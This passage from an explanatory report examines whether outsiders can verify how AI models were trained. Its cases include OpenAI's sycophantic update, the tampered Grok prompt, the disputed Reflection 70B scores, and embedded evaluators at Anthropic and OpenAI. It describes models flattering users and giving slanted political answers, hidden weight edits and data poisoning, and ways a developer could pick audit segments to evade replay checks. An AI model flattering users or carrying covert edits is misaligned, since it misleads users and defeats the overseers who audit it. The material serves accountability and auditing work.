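Even with full access to its own training records, OpenAI could explain the flattery only tentatively. The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery. In particular, it believed that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. A developer can therefore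 describe its training honestly and still be unsure whether a particular part of it changed an answer. The news update is simpler because it has one dataset and the verifier can retrain without the suspect articles.

Outsiders had little to check. OpenAI did not proactively announce the update because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had not described them in enough detail.

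### A changed instruction

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they asked about something else. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the change had bypassed its review process.

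If this account is right, the weights were the same before and after the change. An exact replay or a proof of training would have confirmed xAI's description of the model even while users were getting slanted answers from it.

Grok's answers were public and so are not in doubt, but their cause is less certain because the main evidence for it is xAI's own statement. The company did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget noted in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. That fits the company's account of a changed prompt, but chatbots often invent explanations for their own behaviour. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for a similar incident in February. The company did not say whether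 the May change was linked to answers in which Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

Afterwards, xAI posted Grok's system prompts on GitHub and promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and extra checks on employees who change prompts. Outsiders can now read the published prompts and see when they change, but they can't tell whether the live service uses the same text. If the model were open-weight, a verifier could run the weights with the published prompt and apply the test that Gao and colleagues developed, but with a closed model the verifier has no copy to compare.

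The change to Grok was also clumsy, and people noticed it within a day because Grok brought up the topic in unrelated conversations. An instruction to mention a fraud conviction only when someone asks about the politician would have affected far fewer conversations and looked like an ordinary mistake.

### A fine-tune that outsiders could not reproduce

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, who ran the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he called "the world's top open-source model". He said he had trained it on synthetic data from another startup, Glaive AI. Like the developer of the news update, he named a base model and a source of data. VentureBeat (2024) reported on what happened next.

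Independent evaluators reran the benchmarks and could not reproduce the announced scores. About a month later, Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published a post-mortem in which he blamed a bug in the evaluation code for inflating some of the results. The table compares the announced scores with his revised ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Announced | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 89.9% | 90.9% |
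| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH | Competition maths | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 90.1% | 87.6% |

Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, objected that at least four had changed.

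The base model was also in question. *OpenAI's o1 models recognize and fix mistakes*, a news digest from DeepLearning.AI, mentions evidence that Shumer had started from the older Llama 3. Anyone with the models' weights can check such a claim, because the weights of a lightly fine-tuned model should be much closer to those of its real base than to those of a related model.

The most serious allegation came from some users who suspected that the private service through which many people first tried Reflection was passing their questions to Claude, Anthropic's model. On Hugging Face, a user called gileneo cited the way the service split text into tokens, the system message it revealed and its answers to certain questions. Different model families split text differently, so the point at which a token limit cuts off an answer can reveal which family produced it. Chaudhary acknowledged that people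 could reproduce some of the strange behaviour but denied using Claude, and VentureBeat's report did not resolve the matter.

Along with his post-mortem, Chaudhary released weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code, far more than most developers provide. One reader soon searched the data and found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times, which suggests that ChatGPT wrote much of the data.

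But the files came too late to settle the argument. A sceptic on Reddit pointed out that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model that imitated the disputed service's behaviour. If Shumer had published hashes of the weights and data on 5 September, anyone could have checked whether the files released in October were the same. The scripts and data make a reference run possible, and Shumer said he was still trying to reproduce the scores.

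Outsiders exposed the problem because Shumer had made a spectacular claim that they could test with benchmarks. If a developer announces a modest improvement in news summaries and delivers it, nobody has a reason to check the model for other changes.

### Edits that nobody would notice

None of these three cases was a hidden edit to a model's weights. PoisonGPT was, but it became public because its creators announced it. This offers little reassurance, because news reports can cover only the faults that somebody noticed, and a successful hidden edit goes undetected.

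The absence of known cases is compatible with hidden edits being nonexistent or fairly common, because nobody knows what fraction of them outsiders discover. As an invented example, if outsiders discovered 1% of the hidden edits in released models and developers had released 69 edited models, there would still be about a 50% chance that nobody had discovered any of them (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5).

### Reviewers inside the companies

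Someone with access to a model's training might catch what the public misses. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that this is not enough, partly because some of the most serious risks arise while a company is using a model internally. Testing only the final checkpoint is also a poor way to find out how the company made the model.

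In October 2026, Anthropic began giving what it calls employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. One reason Anthropic gives in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require some redactions.

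These terms could make it possible to check how Anthropic trained an update. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged that embedded evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. In that pledge, he did not mention replaying a particular training run and comparing the result with the released weights, which is a different check from assessing the process.

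Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title's question with "No". He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also doubts METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Reviewers' independence matters more when evidence is redacted, because readers have to trust conclusions they can't check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

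This would be less of a problem for a claim about training. If METR replayed the news update and every bit matched, it could report that in one sentence without revealing any articles or settings. A second reviewer with no ties to either organisation could then repeat the replay, which would partly answer Gyges.

METR had much less access when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on the internal version of that report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers could judge Anthropic's arguments about how it trained its models, but could not check whether the training had happened as described.

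Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low, a claim closely related to hidden edits. The public version covers it in less than a page of a section more than 65 pages long. That section is mainly about catastrophic harm, so a hidden edit that caused a few false answers about a politician would probably fall outside it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

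In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The table lists the access most relevant to checking an update.

| Assessor | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and records of interventions in training | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers |
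| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed |
| Transluce | A few models, selected evaluations, and transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs | Judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation |
| Goodfire | Models' internal signals | Help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training |

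Apollo's terms come closest to what a verifier of the news update would need. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will have checkpoints, data and computing power, the main things needed for a replay.

The problem is that OpenAI provides "selected" checkpoints and "relevant" data. Suppose the developer of the news update divides its run into 20 segments and lets the verifier replay five. If the verifier picks the five at random, it has a 25% chance of including the segment with the undeclared batch, but a developer who picks them can reduce that chance to zero by leaving the segment out.

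Transluce's pilot is narrower. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit says that the pilot will last six weeks, starting in early December, and that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

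Critics told NPR that OpenAI's arrangements with outside assessors fall short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, republished by MPR News, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

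Conversations with staff could save the verifier from searching the whole run, for example if an employee knew that somebody had added 50 false articles at step 1,000. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Replaying the right segment of the run would let Apollo establish it independently.

A more basic limitation is that the assessors mainly look for models that act against their developer's wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to want those models found. But a model with a hidden edit does what its developer wants, and the developer would decide how much to show the assessors.

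*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection to auditing, which is that AI companies don't usually make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. The claim about the news update, "We fine-tuned this base model on these articles," is unusual because it is specific enough to falsify. A reviewer with the complete training record could test it in an afternoon.

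### What the law makes developers disclose

Developers can publish a description of their training data without an outside reviewer, and two laws now require them to do so. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the largest websites they collected text from, but not individual documents.

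California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether they used synthetic data. The requirement also covers substantial modifications, which can include fine-tuning.

Checks on these statements are limited. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine providers. But according to the Act's preamble, the AI Office, the body that supervises these models, should monitor whether providers have met their obligations but is not expected to assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance. AB 2013 does not provide for routine audits.

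The developer of the news update could probably satisfy both laws by naming the articles' publishers, the period they cover and their approximate number. That summary would be the same whether or not 200 of the 100,000 articles were false. Neither law requires a hash of the dataset, which would take minutes to compute and would make any later change to the articles detectable.
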